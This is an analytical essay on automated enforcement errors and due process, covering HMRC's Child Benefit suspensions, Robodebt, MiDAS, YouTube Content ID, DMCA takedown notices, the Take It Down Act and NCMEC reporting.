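For trips to most European countries, people received a 14-page form with 73 questions, 27 of them about their partner. It asked for payslips and letters from an employer, a doctor and a school. HMRC had not tested the form. Honest families lost their payments and had to gather this evidence to get them back.

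#### How many suspensions were wrong

The National Audit Office compared the two stages by counting every match that HMRC investigated, including those that the payroll check cleared.

| | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by a payroll check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Otherwise confirmed eligible | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
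| Undecided in April 2026 | 0 | 628 (3%) |

By April 2026, HMRC had confirmed that 14,156 families, 59% of the claimants suspended in the rollout, were eligible. A National Audit Office press release puts the number of genuine claimants suspended without warning at "over 8000", which seems to leave out the 5,327 whom HMRC cleared by checking payroll records, although they had lost their payments too. In the pilot, HMRC checked payroll records before suspending payments, so the people cleared by that check lost nothing.

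HMRC's chief executive gave newer figures in a September letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee (Marks, 2026). By late July, HMRC had closed about 23,700 of the cases. It found some 14,400 claimants eligible and 9,300, or 39%, ineligible.

Earlier counts varied widely. The BBC's *HMRC's suspension of child benefit payments 'cavalier'* reported Marks as saying that HMRC had confirmed about 15% of the claimants as eligible by the end of October 2025. Most cases were still open, so that figure could understate the error rate. By the end of December, about 92% of the closed cases had ended in the claimant's favour. In January HMRC put the wrongly suspended share at 71% or more, and in March it lowered this to about 60%.

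The swings occur because eligible claimants tend to reply quickly, and a payroll record can clear them at once, while HMRC can usually confirm that someone is ineligible only after deadlines have passed. Closed cases are therefore a biased sample until nearly all cases are closed. Anyone quoting an error rate in the first months of an enforcement campaign should first check how many cases remain open.

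Even the final figures depend on HMRC's procedure. HMRC ends payments to people who do not respond, and PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026) reports Marks's account that HMRC deemed customers who answered no letters or calls to have left the country. Failure to respond is some evidence of emigration, but a resident family that missed the letters would also count as ineligible. The Detail reports that around 14% of the pilot's findings of ineligibility were later overturned on appeal. HMRC may also have cleared some claimants who had moved abroad, because it eventually let those in the rollout confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents.

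As with Meta's removals, people wrongly penalised can be a tiny share of everyone screened and still be most of those penalised. HMRC correctly predicted that the eligible people affected by the scheme would make up less than 1% of all recipients. There were 14,400 of them, about 0.2% of 6.9 million. But of the 826 claimants in Northern Ireland whom HMRC investigated, 744 (90%) were eligible.

### Why the pilot's precision did not last

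The ineligible share fell from 54% in the pilot to 38% because the matches became less reliable or the decisions more lenient. The pilot was large and used a random sample, so chance does not explain the fall. Moving the payroll check later explains why 5,327 more families lost their payments, but it does not explain the fall, because in both stages the auditors counted the people whom the check cleared. Without those people, the share still fell from 61% to 49%.

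One possible explanation is the period that the travel records covered. The pilot looked for absences in the previous 12 months, while the rollout went back five years. HMRC had not planned this change and noticed it only after the rollout had begun, because the share of claimants whom the Home Office matched stayed about the same. A steady match rate does not guarantee that the flags are as accurate as before. A longer period gives each family more trips on which a return journey can go missing, just as repeated checks on one user raise the chance of a false flag. It also picks up people who were abroad years ago and have since come home, and even parents whose child was born after the absence.

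HMRC said that telephone confirmation made it easier to prove eligibility, and the auditors thought this probably lowered the standard of evidence. HMRC also said that the payroll check was less rigorous in the rollout than in the pilot and favoured the claimant. If so, part of the fall came from how HMRC decided cases rather than from worse travel matches. The published data can't separate these causes.

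HMRC made the consequences worse by opening enquiries so quickly. It opened about 2,000 in the first seven weeks, then as many as 5,240 a week. Claimants had a month to reply, so answers to the first large batches, which went out in mid-September, arrived around mid-October. By then HMRC had opened more than 13,000 enquiries, and it opened roughly another 10,000 before stopping at the end of the month. If it had waited for the results of one large batch before sending the next, it would have learned of the problem after opening far fewer enquiries.

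Wrongful suspensions also last longer when many claims are suspended at once, because eligible claimants wait in a longer queue. HMRC had finished 76% of the eligible cases by mid-November and 93% by the end of December, which left about 1,000 eligible families waiting into the new year. HMRC could not tell the auditors the average wait.

Nobody outside the operational teams reviewed the changes in advance. Staff decided at a workshop in May 2025 to move the payroll check and lengthen the form. That summer, a government board that oversees data sharing approved the wider use of the travel records based on the pilot, and HMRC did not tell it that the process would change. The Detail obtained an internal forecast that still put the share of suspended claimants who would prove ineligible at 64%. A pilot measures the accuracy of a whole procedure, including its data, staff, forms and checks,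 so an agency that replaces several of those parts needs a new pilot.

### What HMRC changed before it resumed

HMRC began correcting the process in October and November 2025. It checked payroll records for everyone already under investigation, restored payments, apologised and gave people four more weeks to send evidence. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people. HMRC cited the low number of complaints and payouts as evidence of how claimants had fared. But it offered compensation only to those who could show financial loss or distress, so most wrongly suspended families may never have asked for it.

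HMRC changed the order of events when it restarted the scheme in March 2026. Claimants now have at least a month to reply while payments continue. If they don't reply, HMRC suspends payments and gives them another month before making a final decision. Experienced staff are gradually taking over, the payroll check comes first again, and the travel data include ferries and the Channel Tunnel. HMRC excludes Northern Ireland claimants who left through Ireland and cases where the child was born after the absence. It also cut the initial form to 15 questions and let people send evidence online.

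HMRC opened 50 new enquiries a week at first, and 100 from late April. By 27 July it had opened almost 4,100 and closed about 650, and almost half of those closed ended in a finding of ineligibility. Marks compares this favourably with the 39% in the first rollout. The fairer comparison is with the 49% among people whom the payroll check had not cleared, because HMRC now runs that check first and excludes the people it clears. On that basis the matching has improved little so far, although early results may again understate the ineligible share. Wrongly suspected families now keep their benefit while they reply, which is the more important gain.

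The payroll check does not cover people who are self-employed or living on benefits. According to The Detail, these groups make up the majority of cases.

HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million, compared with the £128 million it had assumed for the first year. It had forecast savings of £366 million over five years, a return of about £14 for every pound spent. Marks now expects savings to fall short of the published estimate of roughly £350 million, and proposes to make up some of the shortfall by searching a longer period for absences. He promises safeguards against investigating people whose absence came before their claim. HMRC should test the longer period on a small group first, given what happened when the period grew to five years.

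### Earlier failures in Michigan, Australia and California

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced software called MiDAS in 2013. It compared claimants' statements with employers' records, sent questionnaires about any discrepancy, and could treat a failure to reply as grounds for finding fraud. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people no longer checked. The penalty was up to four times the alleged overpayment, plus interest, and the state collected it from wages and tax refunds. In a review that ended in 2017, the agency reversed about 85% of roughly 40,000 fraud findings that the software had made alone. It also reversed 44% of about 22,600 findings involving staff, so human involvement reduced errors but still left many. Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that claimants could seek damages from the state, which later settled for $20 million.

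Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, relied on a mistaken calculation. It took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it evenly across 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported while on benefits. Someone who earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then went on benefits and correctly reported no income for the other half, would appear to have hidden A$500 in each fortnight on benefits. The recipient then had to disprove the debt, often with payslips that were years old. In 2021 the Federal Court put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from some 433,000 people. A royal commission found in 2023 that the scheme had been neither fair nor legal. The government cancelled or refunded the debts, paid A$112 million in compensation and agreed in 2025 to pay another A$475 million.

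California's case resembles machine-scale fraud more closely, because criminals filed huge numbers of unemployment claims in other people's names during the pandemic. Around the end of 2020, the state froze about 1.1 million claims that a contractor's software had flagged as suspicious. California's Legislative Analyst's Office later reported that about 600,000 of them, or 55%, proved legitimate. In a 2021 settlement, the state agreed to keep paying many existing claimants if reviewing their continued eligibility took more than two weeks.

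### The Mathews factors applied to Child Benefit

*Mathews* does not bind a British agency, but its three factors can show whether HMRC's savings justified stopping payments first.

The private interest is moderate for most families and large for some. Child Benefit spending is £13.3 billion across 6.9 million families, or about £37 a week each. Families at every income level can claim it, though those with high earners may have to pay it back, so the benefit resembles Eldridge's more than New York's welfare payments. A parent with no savings could still suffer serious hardship from losing it without warning.

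The risk of error was high, since 61% of the suspensions in the rollout affected eligible families. The value of additional safeguards was also high. An early payroll check could have spared up to 5,327 families, more than a third of those whose payments HMRC wrongly suspended. Asking families whether they had actually taken the flight, as an advice organisation later suggested, would have identified others.

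The government has a real interest in reducing fraud and error in Child Benefit, which the National Audit Office's *HM Revenue & Customs 2025-26* (2026) puts at £270 million a year, enough for the auditors to qualify their opinion on HMRC's accounts again. But the relevant cost is only what HMRC would have lost by asking claimants before stopping their payments. A month of payments is worth about £160, so paying all 9,300 ineligible claimants for another month would have cost about £1.5 million, or 2.5% of the £60 million that the rollout saved. Four more months of payments would have cost about £6 million, and HMRC could have tried to recover some of it.

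Nearly all the savings came from ending payments that might otherwise have continued for years, and HMRC would have made those savings with or without the suspensions. The suspensions withheld about £2.3 million a month from the 14,400 eligible families.

The cost rule for setting thresholds leads to the same conclusion. Stopping payments before giving notice prevents at most £160 of loss per ineligible claimant for each month of notice. If a month's wrongful suspension does £160 of harm to an eligible family, HMRC should stop payments first only when the probability of ineligibility is above 50%. If the harm is £320, counting the stress, borrowing and paperwork, the threshold rises to 67%. The probability was 39% in the rollout, below both thresholds, and 61% in the pilot, above only the lower one. This suggests that suspending without warning was already doubtful before anything went wrong.

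The early payroll check also seems unlikely to have added much work, since HMRC ended up doing a simplified version of it for everyone and handling more than 22,500 calls from claimants. Skipping it mostly delayed the work until families were already without their money.

### Fraud that drains a fund before a hearing

The case for stopping payments before a hearing is much stronger when software files the claims, because one operator can submit thousands of applications in stolen names, collect the money and disappear before an agency opens an enquiry. California's state auditor reported in January 2021 that the state had paid about $10.4 billion on claims it later considered possibly fraudulent because it could not verify the claimants' identities. Pandemic claims could be backdated, so a first payment could be worth thousands of dollars. Colleges have a similar problem with fake applicants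 who enrol to collect student aid.

Black's objection in *Goldberg* applies fully here. A month's delay costs £160 on one Child Benefit claim, but it could cost a large part of the budget if new fraudulent claims arrive every day. The *Goldberg* majority also recognised that officials may act before a hearing when the public faces harm and the private interest is less important, as when they seize spoiled food. An agency can reasonably withhold a first payment until it has established the claimant's identity.

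That doesn't justify freezing every suspicious claim until someone can review it. More than half of the people whose claims California froze were entitled to the money, and because unemployment benefits replace lost wages, their need was often closer to that of the welfare recipients in *Goldberg*. Agencies also have options besides paying a claim or stopping it. Suppose an agency flags 1,000 claims worth $300 a week each, half of them fraudulent, and needs four weeks to review them (these figures are invented).

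| Response during the four weeks | Paid to fraudsters | Withheld from honest claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Keep paying | $600,000 | $0 |
| Stop all payments | $0 | $600,000 |
| Pay half | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Hold for one week, then pay | $450,000 | $150,000 |
| Identity check within two days that misjudges 5% of each group | $30,000 | about $71,000 |

Each of the first four responses produces a total loss of $600,000. Partial payments and short holds only shift the loss between the public and honest claimants, because they give the agency no new information about which claimants are honest. The identity check reduces both losses because it adds information. The payroll check did the same for Child Benefit.

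Paying part of a benefit before a hearing can still help someone who already receives it, because losing the half of their income that pays for food would hurt more than losing the rest. Partial payment does little to stop bulk fraud, since an operator who receives half as much per claim can file twice as many.

A short hold is useful if the agency uses the time to investigate, for example by calling the claimant or checking whether many claims pay into one bank account. It also needs a firm deadline, after which payment resumes automatically unless the agency produces evidence specific to that claim. A backlog then costs the agency money. Without that rule, claimants go unpaid while they wait for the agency to reach their cases, as happened in California and the UK.

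A quick identity check, if it works, is the best first response to claims in stolen or invented names. Honest people without a passport, a good phone camera or a stable address may fail it. In the table, 25 honest claimants fail and go without payment for the full four weeks, losing $1,200 each, while the 475 who pass lose about $86 each. Those who fail need another way to prove their identity, such as an appointment in person. The check also confirms only identity, so it would not have helped with Child Benefit, where HMRC generally knew who the claimants were and doubted only where they lived.

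### Limits of the comparison with machine-made fraud

Most people in the British, Michigan and Australian cases were real individuals whom an agency suspected of making a mistake or cheating on their own behalf. HMRC says that most fraud and error in Child Benefit arises because claimants have not reported a change in their circumstances. The error rates in these cases come from checks that relied on flight records, averaged incomes and unanswered questionnaires, so they do not predict how often a system that looks for bulk applications or bot accounts will be wrong.

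The legal setting also differs, since benefits are a statutory entitlement, while private platforms' duties to their users depend on contracts and newer laws.

Writing to a claimant before imposing a penalty protects no one if the claimant is invented, and an agency that waits a month for a reply pays another month of benefits. But treating silence as proof would still be a mistake when fraud is automated. An operator with a language model can answer every letter on time and attach plausible documents, while a real person who has moved, fallen ill or misunderstood the form may not answer at all.

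## Automated takedown notices, copyright claims and crime reports

HMRC picked its own suspects and compensated some of the families it had wronged. Many other systems act on accusations from outside, such as when a record label makes a copyright claim on a video, a removal service reports a link, or a company reports a suspected crime. Software now writes many of these accusations and decides many of them. The accuser seldom faces consequences for being wrong, and the platform that receives the accusation often risks more by ignoring it than by acting on it.

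### The incentive to send weak accusations

Suppose a removal service spends c on sending a notice and gains B if the platform removes the material. Let p be the chance of removal, q the chance that the service later has to pay for a false notice, and L the amount it would pay. Sending the notice is profitable when:

p × B > c + q × L

In an invented example, if a removal is worth $1, sending a notice by software costs a tenth of a cent, and senders are never penalized, then a notice is worth sending at a one-in-a-thousand chance of removal. If the expected penalty, q × L, were ten cents, the chance would have to be about 10%. In real systems too, the accuser's profit depends on whether the platform removes the material, not on whether the accusation is true, so a platform that checks less attracts more bad notices.

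### How YouTube handles a copyright claim

YouTube's Content ID is one of the largest systems of this kind, and YouTube publishes detailed figures on it. Film studios, record labels and other rightsholders give YouTube reference files of their works. YouTube computes a fingerprint of each file and scans uploads for matches. When it finds one, the software makes a claim on the rightsholder's behalf and, depending on the policy the rightsholder has chosen, blocks the video, gives the rightsholder its advertising revenue or only tracks its viewership.

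YouTube's Content ID made 2,502,941,368 copyright claims in 2025, 14% more than the year before, according to YouTube figures summarized in *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* by the copyright news site TorrentFreak. Only 4,454 rightsholders used the system, an average of about 560,000 claims each. In more than 90% of cases, they left the video up and took the revenue.

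According to YouTube's *Dispute a Content ID claim*, uploaders can dispute a claim if they own the material, have a licence, rely on an exception such as fair use or think the software made a mistake. The claimant then has 30 days to release the claim, reinstate it or file a formal copyright removal request. If the claimant does nothing, the claim lapses.

An uploader whose dispute fails may be able to appeal, and the claimant then has seven days to respond. The claimant can no longer reinstate the claim and must either drop it or file a removal request. If the request is valid, YouTube removes the video and gives the channel a copyright strike, and an uploader who accumulates strikes can lose the whole channel. After a removal, the uploader can still send a counter-notification, a legal request to restore the video. According to YouTube's *About copyright removal requests*, the video may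 then return unless the claimant shows within ten business days that it has gone to court.

| Stage | Who decides | Figures for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Almost always software, following the claimant's policy | 2,502,941,368 claims |
| Dispute | The claimant | 12,840,608 disputes (0.51% of claims), of which uploaders won 67.42% |
| Appeal | The claimant | Uploaders won 75% |
| Last stage before court | The claimant must sue or give up | 10,698 claims |
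| Lawsuit | A court | Fewer than 1% of those 10,698 |

The claimant therefore judges both the dispute and the appeal against its own claim. YouTube's reason is that it doesn't know who licensed what to whom and can't decide what counts as fair use. That is a fair description of its position, but it means that an uploader gets notice and a chance to answer without an impartial decision. At most 106 of the 2.5 billion claims led to a lawsuit. (In the European Union, users can take some platform decisions to outside appeal bodies.)

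Uploaders nevertheless won about 8.7 million disputes, mainly because a claim lapses if the claimant stays silent. This default protects uploaders well, since a rightsholder with half a million claims has to spend time on each one it wants to keep. It also means the 67% is not an error rate, because a claimant may let a valid claim lapse when the video earns only a few cents.

The delay harms some uploaders more than others. YouTube's *Appeal a Content ID claim* says that when both sides want to earn money from a video, its revenue accumulates during the dispute and then goes to the winner. This works much better than HMRC's suspensions did, because neither side can spend the money while its ownership is in doubt. But a blocked video stays hidden and may permanently lose its audience. YouTube lets uploaders of blocked videos skip the dispute and go straight to the appeal, which cuts the wait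 from 30 days to seven but means they risk a strike sooner.

### Why few disputes do not prove few errors

YouTube treats the low dispute rate as a good sign. In its report for the first half of 2022, YouTube called disputes a routine part of a healthy system and said the process gives uploaders "real recourse". Many Content ID matches are hit songs and film scenes, so most claims are probably correct.

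YouTube uploaders disputed 1.13% of the copyright claims that rightsholders made by hand in 2024 and 0.54% of the automatic ones, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*. This counts against the idea that human claimants would make fewer mistakes, but the two groups of claims aren't equally difficult. Rightsholders use manual claims for videos that the software missed, which are likely to include more short or altered excerpts.

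The dispute rate counts only uploaders who notice a claim, understand it, care about it and are willing to object. Many people who post family videos with background music earn nothing from them, so they have no reason to dispute who gets the advertising revenue. Professional creators have more at stake, but some fear the consequences of a dispute. In a reply to an earlier YouTube report, EFF described creators who accepted claims on material they had a right to use because a dispute might lead to strikes and the loss of their channel. One music reviewer accepted every claim and gave up most or all of the direct income from the videos to avoid months of argument. These accounts show why wrongly accused creators might not dispute a claim, but they don't establish how many make that choice.

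YouTube's figures for 2022 also show that few uploaders pursue a dispute to the final stage. Uploaders disputed 3.7 million of the claims from the first half of that year, and claimants prevailed in up to 45% of those disputes, or about 1.7 million. The disputes led to only 24,931 removals and 3,100 counter-notifications. Some uploaders probably had weak cases, and claimants gave in to others on appeal, but the rest stopped before a claimant would have had to sue.

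The number of errors therefore depends on an unknown figure, the share of wrongly accused uploaders who dispute a claim and win. If every successful dispute in 2025 corrected a real error, the totals would be:

| Share of wrongly accused uploaders who dispute and win | Implied wrong claims | Share of all claims |
|---|---|---|
| All | 8.7 million | 0.35% |
| One in 10 | 87 million | 3.5% |
| One in 50 | 433 million | 17% |

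All three rows fit the published figures equally well. To choose between them, someone has to upload material whose copyright status is known and see what the software does.

For *Out of Tune*, Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert privately uploaded several thousand videos and recorded which ones Content ID claimed. It claimed 45% of the videos it should have left alone and missed 45% of those it should have claimed.

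The 45% is a false-positive rate for music the researchers chose, so it doesn't mean that 45% of YouTube's claims are wrong. Suppose 2,000 videos use protected music and 100 use music that anyone may use. At the rates from the test, Content ID would make 1,100 correct claims and 45 wrong ones. About 96% of its claims would be correct, but nearly half of the people who used free music would still receive a claim.

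Bechtold and colleagues found that the matching technology is advanced. They attribute the wrongful claims to copyright trolls, who claim music they have no right to control, and the wider imbalances mainly to YouTube's rules on who may use Content ID. The software may correctly match a recording to a reference file that the claimant had no right to submit, in which case better matching would produce more wrongful claims.

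One bad reference file also causes the same mistake on every matching video. YouTube describes a news channel that submitted public-domain footage of a NASA Mars rover, which led to claims against other channels that had used the footage, including NASA's own. A YouTube team looks for bad files, and when it removes one, YouTube releases all the claims based on that file. This corrects the error even for people who never disputed their claims, which individual appeals can't do.

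#### Open access and false claims

YouTube limits Content ID to approved partners because of the damage a bad file can do. Everyone else can use a web form to ask YouTube to remove particular videos, and 295,531 rightsholders did so in 2025. YouTube's reviewers judged that more than 6% of the requests made through the form probably involved a false claim of ownership, over ten times the rate for its other removal tools. Uploaders sent more than 267,000 counter-notifications, contesting 9.9% of the removals requested through the form, which implies about 2.7 million removals. At 6%, at least 160,000 requests would be false, counting only those the reviewers recognised.

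Some people who send abusive takedown notices impersonate a rightsholder. Others want to hide criticism or take down a competitor's video. Backdaters pretend they published a work before its real author did. YouTube distinguishes such abuse from honest misuse, such as a company using a copyright form to complain about a trademark.

The form's higher rate of counter-notifications is another reason not to treat Content ID's 0.51% as a measure of accuracy, since a removal gives an uploader much more reason to object than a loss of advertising revenue does. In the first half of 2022, YouTube accepted fewer than a quarter of the counter-notifications it received, rejecting those that lacked legally required details, such as a postal address, or gave an irrelevant reason, such as having credited the owner. Some of those uploaders may have had a good case but failed to put it in legal form.

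The audit suggests that restricting access to Content ID also does harm. Major labels used it more effectively than independent ones, so small rightsholders, who find it harder to get access, lose more of their work to copying. If YouTube gave everyone access, the abuse seen on the web form could spread to a tool that makes thousands of claims at once. It would be safer to let more musicians see matches of their work but require stronger proof of ownership before they can block a video or take its revenue.

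### Notices written by software

YouTube's web form and its counter-notifications follow the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law. Under the DMCA, a platform generally isn't liable for its users' copyright infringement if it promptly removes material after a valid notice. A platform that refuses a notice therefore takes on legal risk for a user who may be worth very little to it.

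In 2016 the legal scholars Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield published the best-known study of how takedown notices work in practice. They took a sample from more than 108 million removal requests, nearly all sent to Google's web search. In about one request in 25, the targeted material clearly didn't match the copyrighted work. Nearly 30% of requests were of questionable validity, though not necessarily wrong. They also found that people rarely sent counter-notices.

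The volume of takedown requests has since grown greatly. TorrentFreak's *A DMCA "Bot War"* reports that Google Search handled more than five billion in 2025, or over 14 million a day on average. Google removed 54% of the links and took no action on about 3%. Another 8% repeated earlier requests, and 35% were for pages that Google had not yet listed. The site concludes that software must decide most of these cases, because no staff could read that many.

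Google's 3% is the share of requests in which Google saw a problem, not the share that were wrong. TorrentFreak notes that Google usually spots mistakes when the target has an audience and a reputation, such as Wikipedia or The New York Times, so the owner of an obscure site has less protection. The findings from 2016 can't simply be applied to 2025, because one company, Link-Busters, sent nearly two-thirds of the requests, and it has a good record for accuracy because it reports mainly pirate libraries of books.

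Mistaken takedown requests are harder to correct when the page is not yet in Google's search results, because the owner never sees it disappear and may not suspect that anyone complained. Google keeps a list of more than 1.7 billion links that were reported before they appeared in its results, so that they never will. Many are new addresses for known pirate sites, which removal bots find or predict before Google does.

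#### AI-generated notices at WordPress.com

A host that reads its takedown notices can reject most of them. Automattic's *Transparency Report Update* (2026) describes AI-generated mass notices sent to its blogging service, WordPress.com. TorrentFreak adds that the service received 2,431 notices in the second half of 2025 and rejected 86% of them completely.

A company called Enforcity sent 838 of these notices, or 34%, and Automattic could act on none of them. They were meant to protect performers on the subscription site OnlyFans, but they pointed to empty pages or to search addresses that returned no results, so they took down nobody's work. Staff still had to check them, and rightsholders with valid complaints had to wait behind them. Without Enforcity's notices, WordPress.com would still have rejected about 79%, so AI made an existing problem worse.

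Automattic suspects that senders are paid for submitting reports, whether or not the reports are legitimate. Enforcity charges a flat subscription fee, starting at $29 a month, rather than a fee per notice. But it advertises more than 350 million removals, so volume still helps sell the service.

Enforcity replied that the rejected notices may have had technical or link-structure problems, and that it was refining its checks. It also pointed out that Google removes 95.6% of the links it reports, which it presents as a sign of precision. A high removal rate may reflect precision, but it can also mean that the recipient checks very little. WordPress.com, where people read the notices, removed nothing in response to Enforcity's.

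#### False notices as a way to hide reporting

Some senders know that their notices are false. Press Gazette, a British publication about journalism, investigated a company called Clickout Media, and in early 2026 Google removed the article from its search results because of a copyright notice. Google had restored it by 31 March, but Techdirt points out that it was missing when public interest was probably at its peak. Search Engine Roundtable reported that Google later removed Press Gazette material a second time. Nobody has shown that software wrote these notices.

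Press Gazette also describes a 2023 attack on the British news site Byline Times, in which people copied its articles, published the copies with earlier dates and then accused Byline Times of infringement. A system that compares two texts and treats the one with the earlier date as the original would accept the false claim. Even if the claim is eventually rejected, a few weeks' absence from search results can be enough for the sender.

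#### Penalties for false notices

The DMCA lets people sue anyone who knowingly makes a false statement in a notice. In 2004 the voting-machine company Diebold had to pay $125,000 after using notices against students who had published its leaked emails. Plagiarism Today's *What Happens When AI Files Bad DMCA Takedowns* (2024), by a consultant who sends notices for clients, argues that protections against false notices have become much weaker since then.

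A 2026 ruling supports that view. According to EFF's *Court Rules Against Citizen Journalists in DMCA Takedown Case* (2026), a public-access television station in Waltham, Massachusetts, sent YouTube three notices against 15 videos by Channel 781, a group of volunteer journalists. The videos used short excerpts from recordings of city meetings. YouTube temporarily disabled the whole channel days before a local election.

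The federal court ruled for the station, holding that the sender only had to believe sincerely that the videos infringed copyright and that the law does not require "a perfect or even reasonable fair use analysis". The employee who sent the notices had read about fair use and watched a short video on it. EFF, which represents Channel 781, plans to appeal. It argues that the belief should also have to be reasonable and that there was evidence of political motives.

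Under this standard, careless senders face little legal risk, and q in the formula is close to zero. The case doesn't settle what happens when software sends a notice about a page that no person has looked at. The sender could hardly claim a sincere belief about that page. But a blogger would need a lawyer to test the question, and the lawyer's fee would usually be much more than the page is worth.

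A small, automatic charge for rejected notices would discourage bad notices more than rare lawsuits do. At ten cents per notice, senders would have paid about $15 million for the 3% that Google refused in 2025, while a photographer who made one mistake would have paid ten cents. The charge would work only where someone checks the notices. The platform shouldn't keep the money, because it could then profit from refusing valid notices.

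### The 48-hour rule for intimate images

The Take It Down Act applies notice and takedown to sexual images published without the consent of the person shown, including images made with AI. The criminal ban on knowingly publishing such images took effect in May 2025, according to *Take It Down Act*, a guide from the privacy professionals' association IAPP. Platforms' duties followed on 19 May 2026. According to *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, these duties broadly cover websites, apps and online services that provide a forum for users' content.

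A platform must remove the image within 48 hours of a valid request. The FTC (2026), the US consumer-protection agency that enforces this part of the law, says the duty extends to known identical copies. Each violation can cost a platform $53,088.

#### The case for speed

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson argues in a public video message hosted by the FTC that intimate images "can spread quickly and cause real harm". Evidence from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which helps child victims get images removed, supports this. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* records that one child's abuse images appeared more than 1.4 million times in submissions over 20 years. It also describes classmates using "nudify" apps, which turn an ordinary photo into a fake nude.

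In 2025, platforms took an average of 2.6 days to remove images and videos after a notice from NCMEC, about 14 hours longer than the new limit. NCMEC is a specialist organisation, and its staff had already reviewed the material. Without a legal deadline, a victim who writes alone might well wait longer.

A platform can usually restore a lawful picture that it removed by mistake, but nobody can recall an intimate image that other people have saved. This is a good reason to act before a hearing, and a much better one than HMRC had for stopping Child Benefit, but it applies only when the request is about an intimate image. If someone uses the procedure to hide a news report just before an election, restoring the report later does not repair the harm.

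#### Weak protection against false requests

A removal request under the Act must include a signature, contact details, enough information to find the image and a good-faith statement that it was published without consent. A platform that removes material in good faith is not liable for doing so, even if the material turns out to be lawful. Unlike the DMCA, the Act has no counter-notification procedure and no penalty of its own for a false request.

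Suppose a platform loses $10 in goodwill when it wrongly removes a picture and faces the full $53,088 penalty when it wrongly keeps one. Under the threshold rule, if it counts only its own costs, it should remove any picture with more than about a one-in-5,300 chance of being covered by the Act. Even if only one failure in 100 led to a penalty, the threshold would be about 2%. A platform that wanted to save money would therefore remove almost everything on request and spend nothing on review.

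Some false requests are easy to catch within 48 hours. A reviewer, or fairly simple software, can see that a newspaper article or a clothed politician at a lectern is not an intimate image. Consent is far harder to judge, because a picture an adult performer published willingly can look the same as one a former partner stole. Asking the uploader doesn't establish consent, since an abuser can lie, and restoring the image on the uploader's word could harm the victim again.

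Platforms could therefore reject requests about plainly non-intimate material, hide all other reported material immediately, and let uploaders object while it stays hidden. An adult performer who could prove her identity and her own consent would get her work back. Uploaders would get a hearing, and victims would not have to wait for its result before an image was hidden. This procedure would also limit the damage from the rule on identical copies, under which software can spread one mistaken removal across a whole platform.

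#### Enforcement since May 2026

The FTC opened a website where people can report platforms that act too slowly or offer no way to request removal. The FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) suggests that platforms give each request a number and tell victims how it is progressing. Otherwise, victims can't prove when the 48-hour removal period began.

The FTC also wrote to 12 companies that offer nudify tools, warning that they appeared to be breaking the law by giving victims no way to request removal, and that they could face penalties. These companies are a sensible early target because their products exist to make the images that the Act covers. The letters concern a missing procedure, so they provide no evidence about how accurately larger platforms handle removal requests.

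### Accurate reports that nobody can use

A correct accusation can also waste the time of the people who receive it. US law requires technology companies to report suspected child sexual abuse material to NCMEC's CyberTipline when they become aware of it, and NCMEC passes the reports to the police.

The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025. NCMEC marked more than 53,000 of them, roughly one in 400, as urgent or involving a child in imminent danger. NCMEC's main task is to find those cases quickly, so a report with no names, location or other leads is harmful if it slows that search.

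The number of reports connected with generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Amazon's AI division sent more than 1.1 million of the 2025 reports. NCMEC says Amazon's reports concerned suspected abuse material in data collected for training AI models and contained nothing investigators could use to find an offender or a victim.

Stanford's Center for Internet and Society recounts that nearly half a million AI-related reports arrived in the first half of 2025, 380,000 of them from Amazon. The published figures didn't at first show what those reports were about. Amazon later said that none of its reports concerned AI-generated images. They concerned old pictures of real victims, which Amazon had found by comparing hashes with a database of known abuse images. The only connection with AI was that Amazon had planned to train models on the data.

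The matches may well have been highly accurate. NCMEC's analysts review an image or video at least three times before they add its hash to the list that companies use. But an accurate match doesn't ensure that the report helps anyone. According to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, Amazon said that the data came from outside sources and that it could give no further details. Amazon also said that when it set up the reporting channel in 2024, it told NCMEC that it would lack the information for actionable reports.

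Amazon was right to search its training data and remove the images. Its failure to say where they came from is harder to defend, because a website's address could have let NCMEC ask the host to remove them. The Star's *Amazon found 'high volume' of child sex abuse material in AI training data* (2026) links the surge to the race to collect huge amounts of data for AI models. A company that records each file's source during collection can later make a useful report if it finds a match.

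The bulk reports also distorted the public picture of AI abuse. AI-related reports grew about 22-fold in 2025 with Amazon included, but only about sixfold, to roughly 400,000, without it. More than 182,000 of those 400,000 involved people who possessed AI-made abuse material, generated it or tried to generate it. In its breakdown, NCMEC counts about 7,000 reports of users who generated or possessed such material and at least 30,000 reports of users who tried to generate it by uploading something. The growth is real and serious, but anyone who took the 1.5 million reports as a count of AI-made images would have greatly overestimated the number.

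Amazon's reports may not have caused the worst delays, because NCMEC could recognise them as a group from one sender. Amazon also says its funding helped NCMEC improve the systems that sort reports. Poor reports are harder to set aside when they are scattered among good ones. More than 10% of the industry's reports in 2025, over two million, lacked enough information to determine even where the offence took place. NCMEC makes such reports available to federal investigators but cannot send them to a local police force.

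A company that fails to report a crime it knows about breaks the law, but a vague report only makes extra work for NCMEC and the police. NCMEC notifies companies whose reports consistently lack substance and names the worst. Its list for 2025 has 12 companies for which more than half of reports didn't show where the offence happened, including Amazon AI Services, the dating app Grindr and Elon Musk's X.AI. NCMEC saw significant improvements from all three in early 2026, so they evidently could have sent better reports earlier. The improvements led to more usable referrals to the police and more requests to hosts to remove material.

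## Appeals, what reversal rates show and who decides

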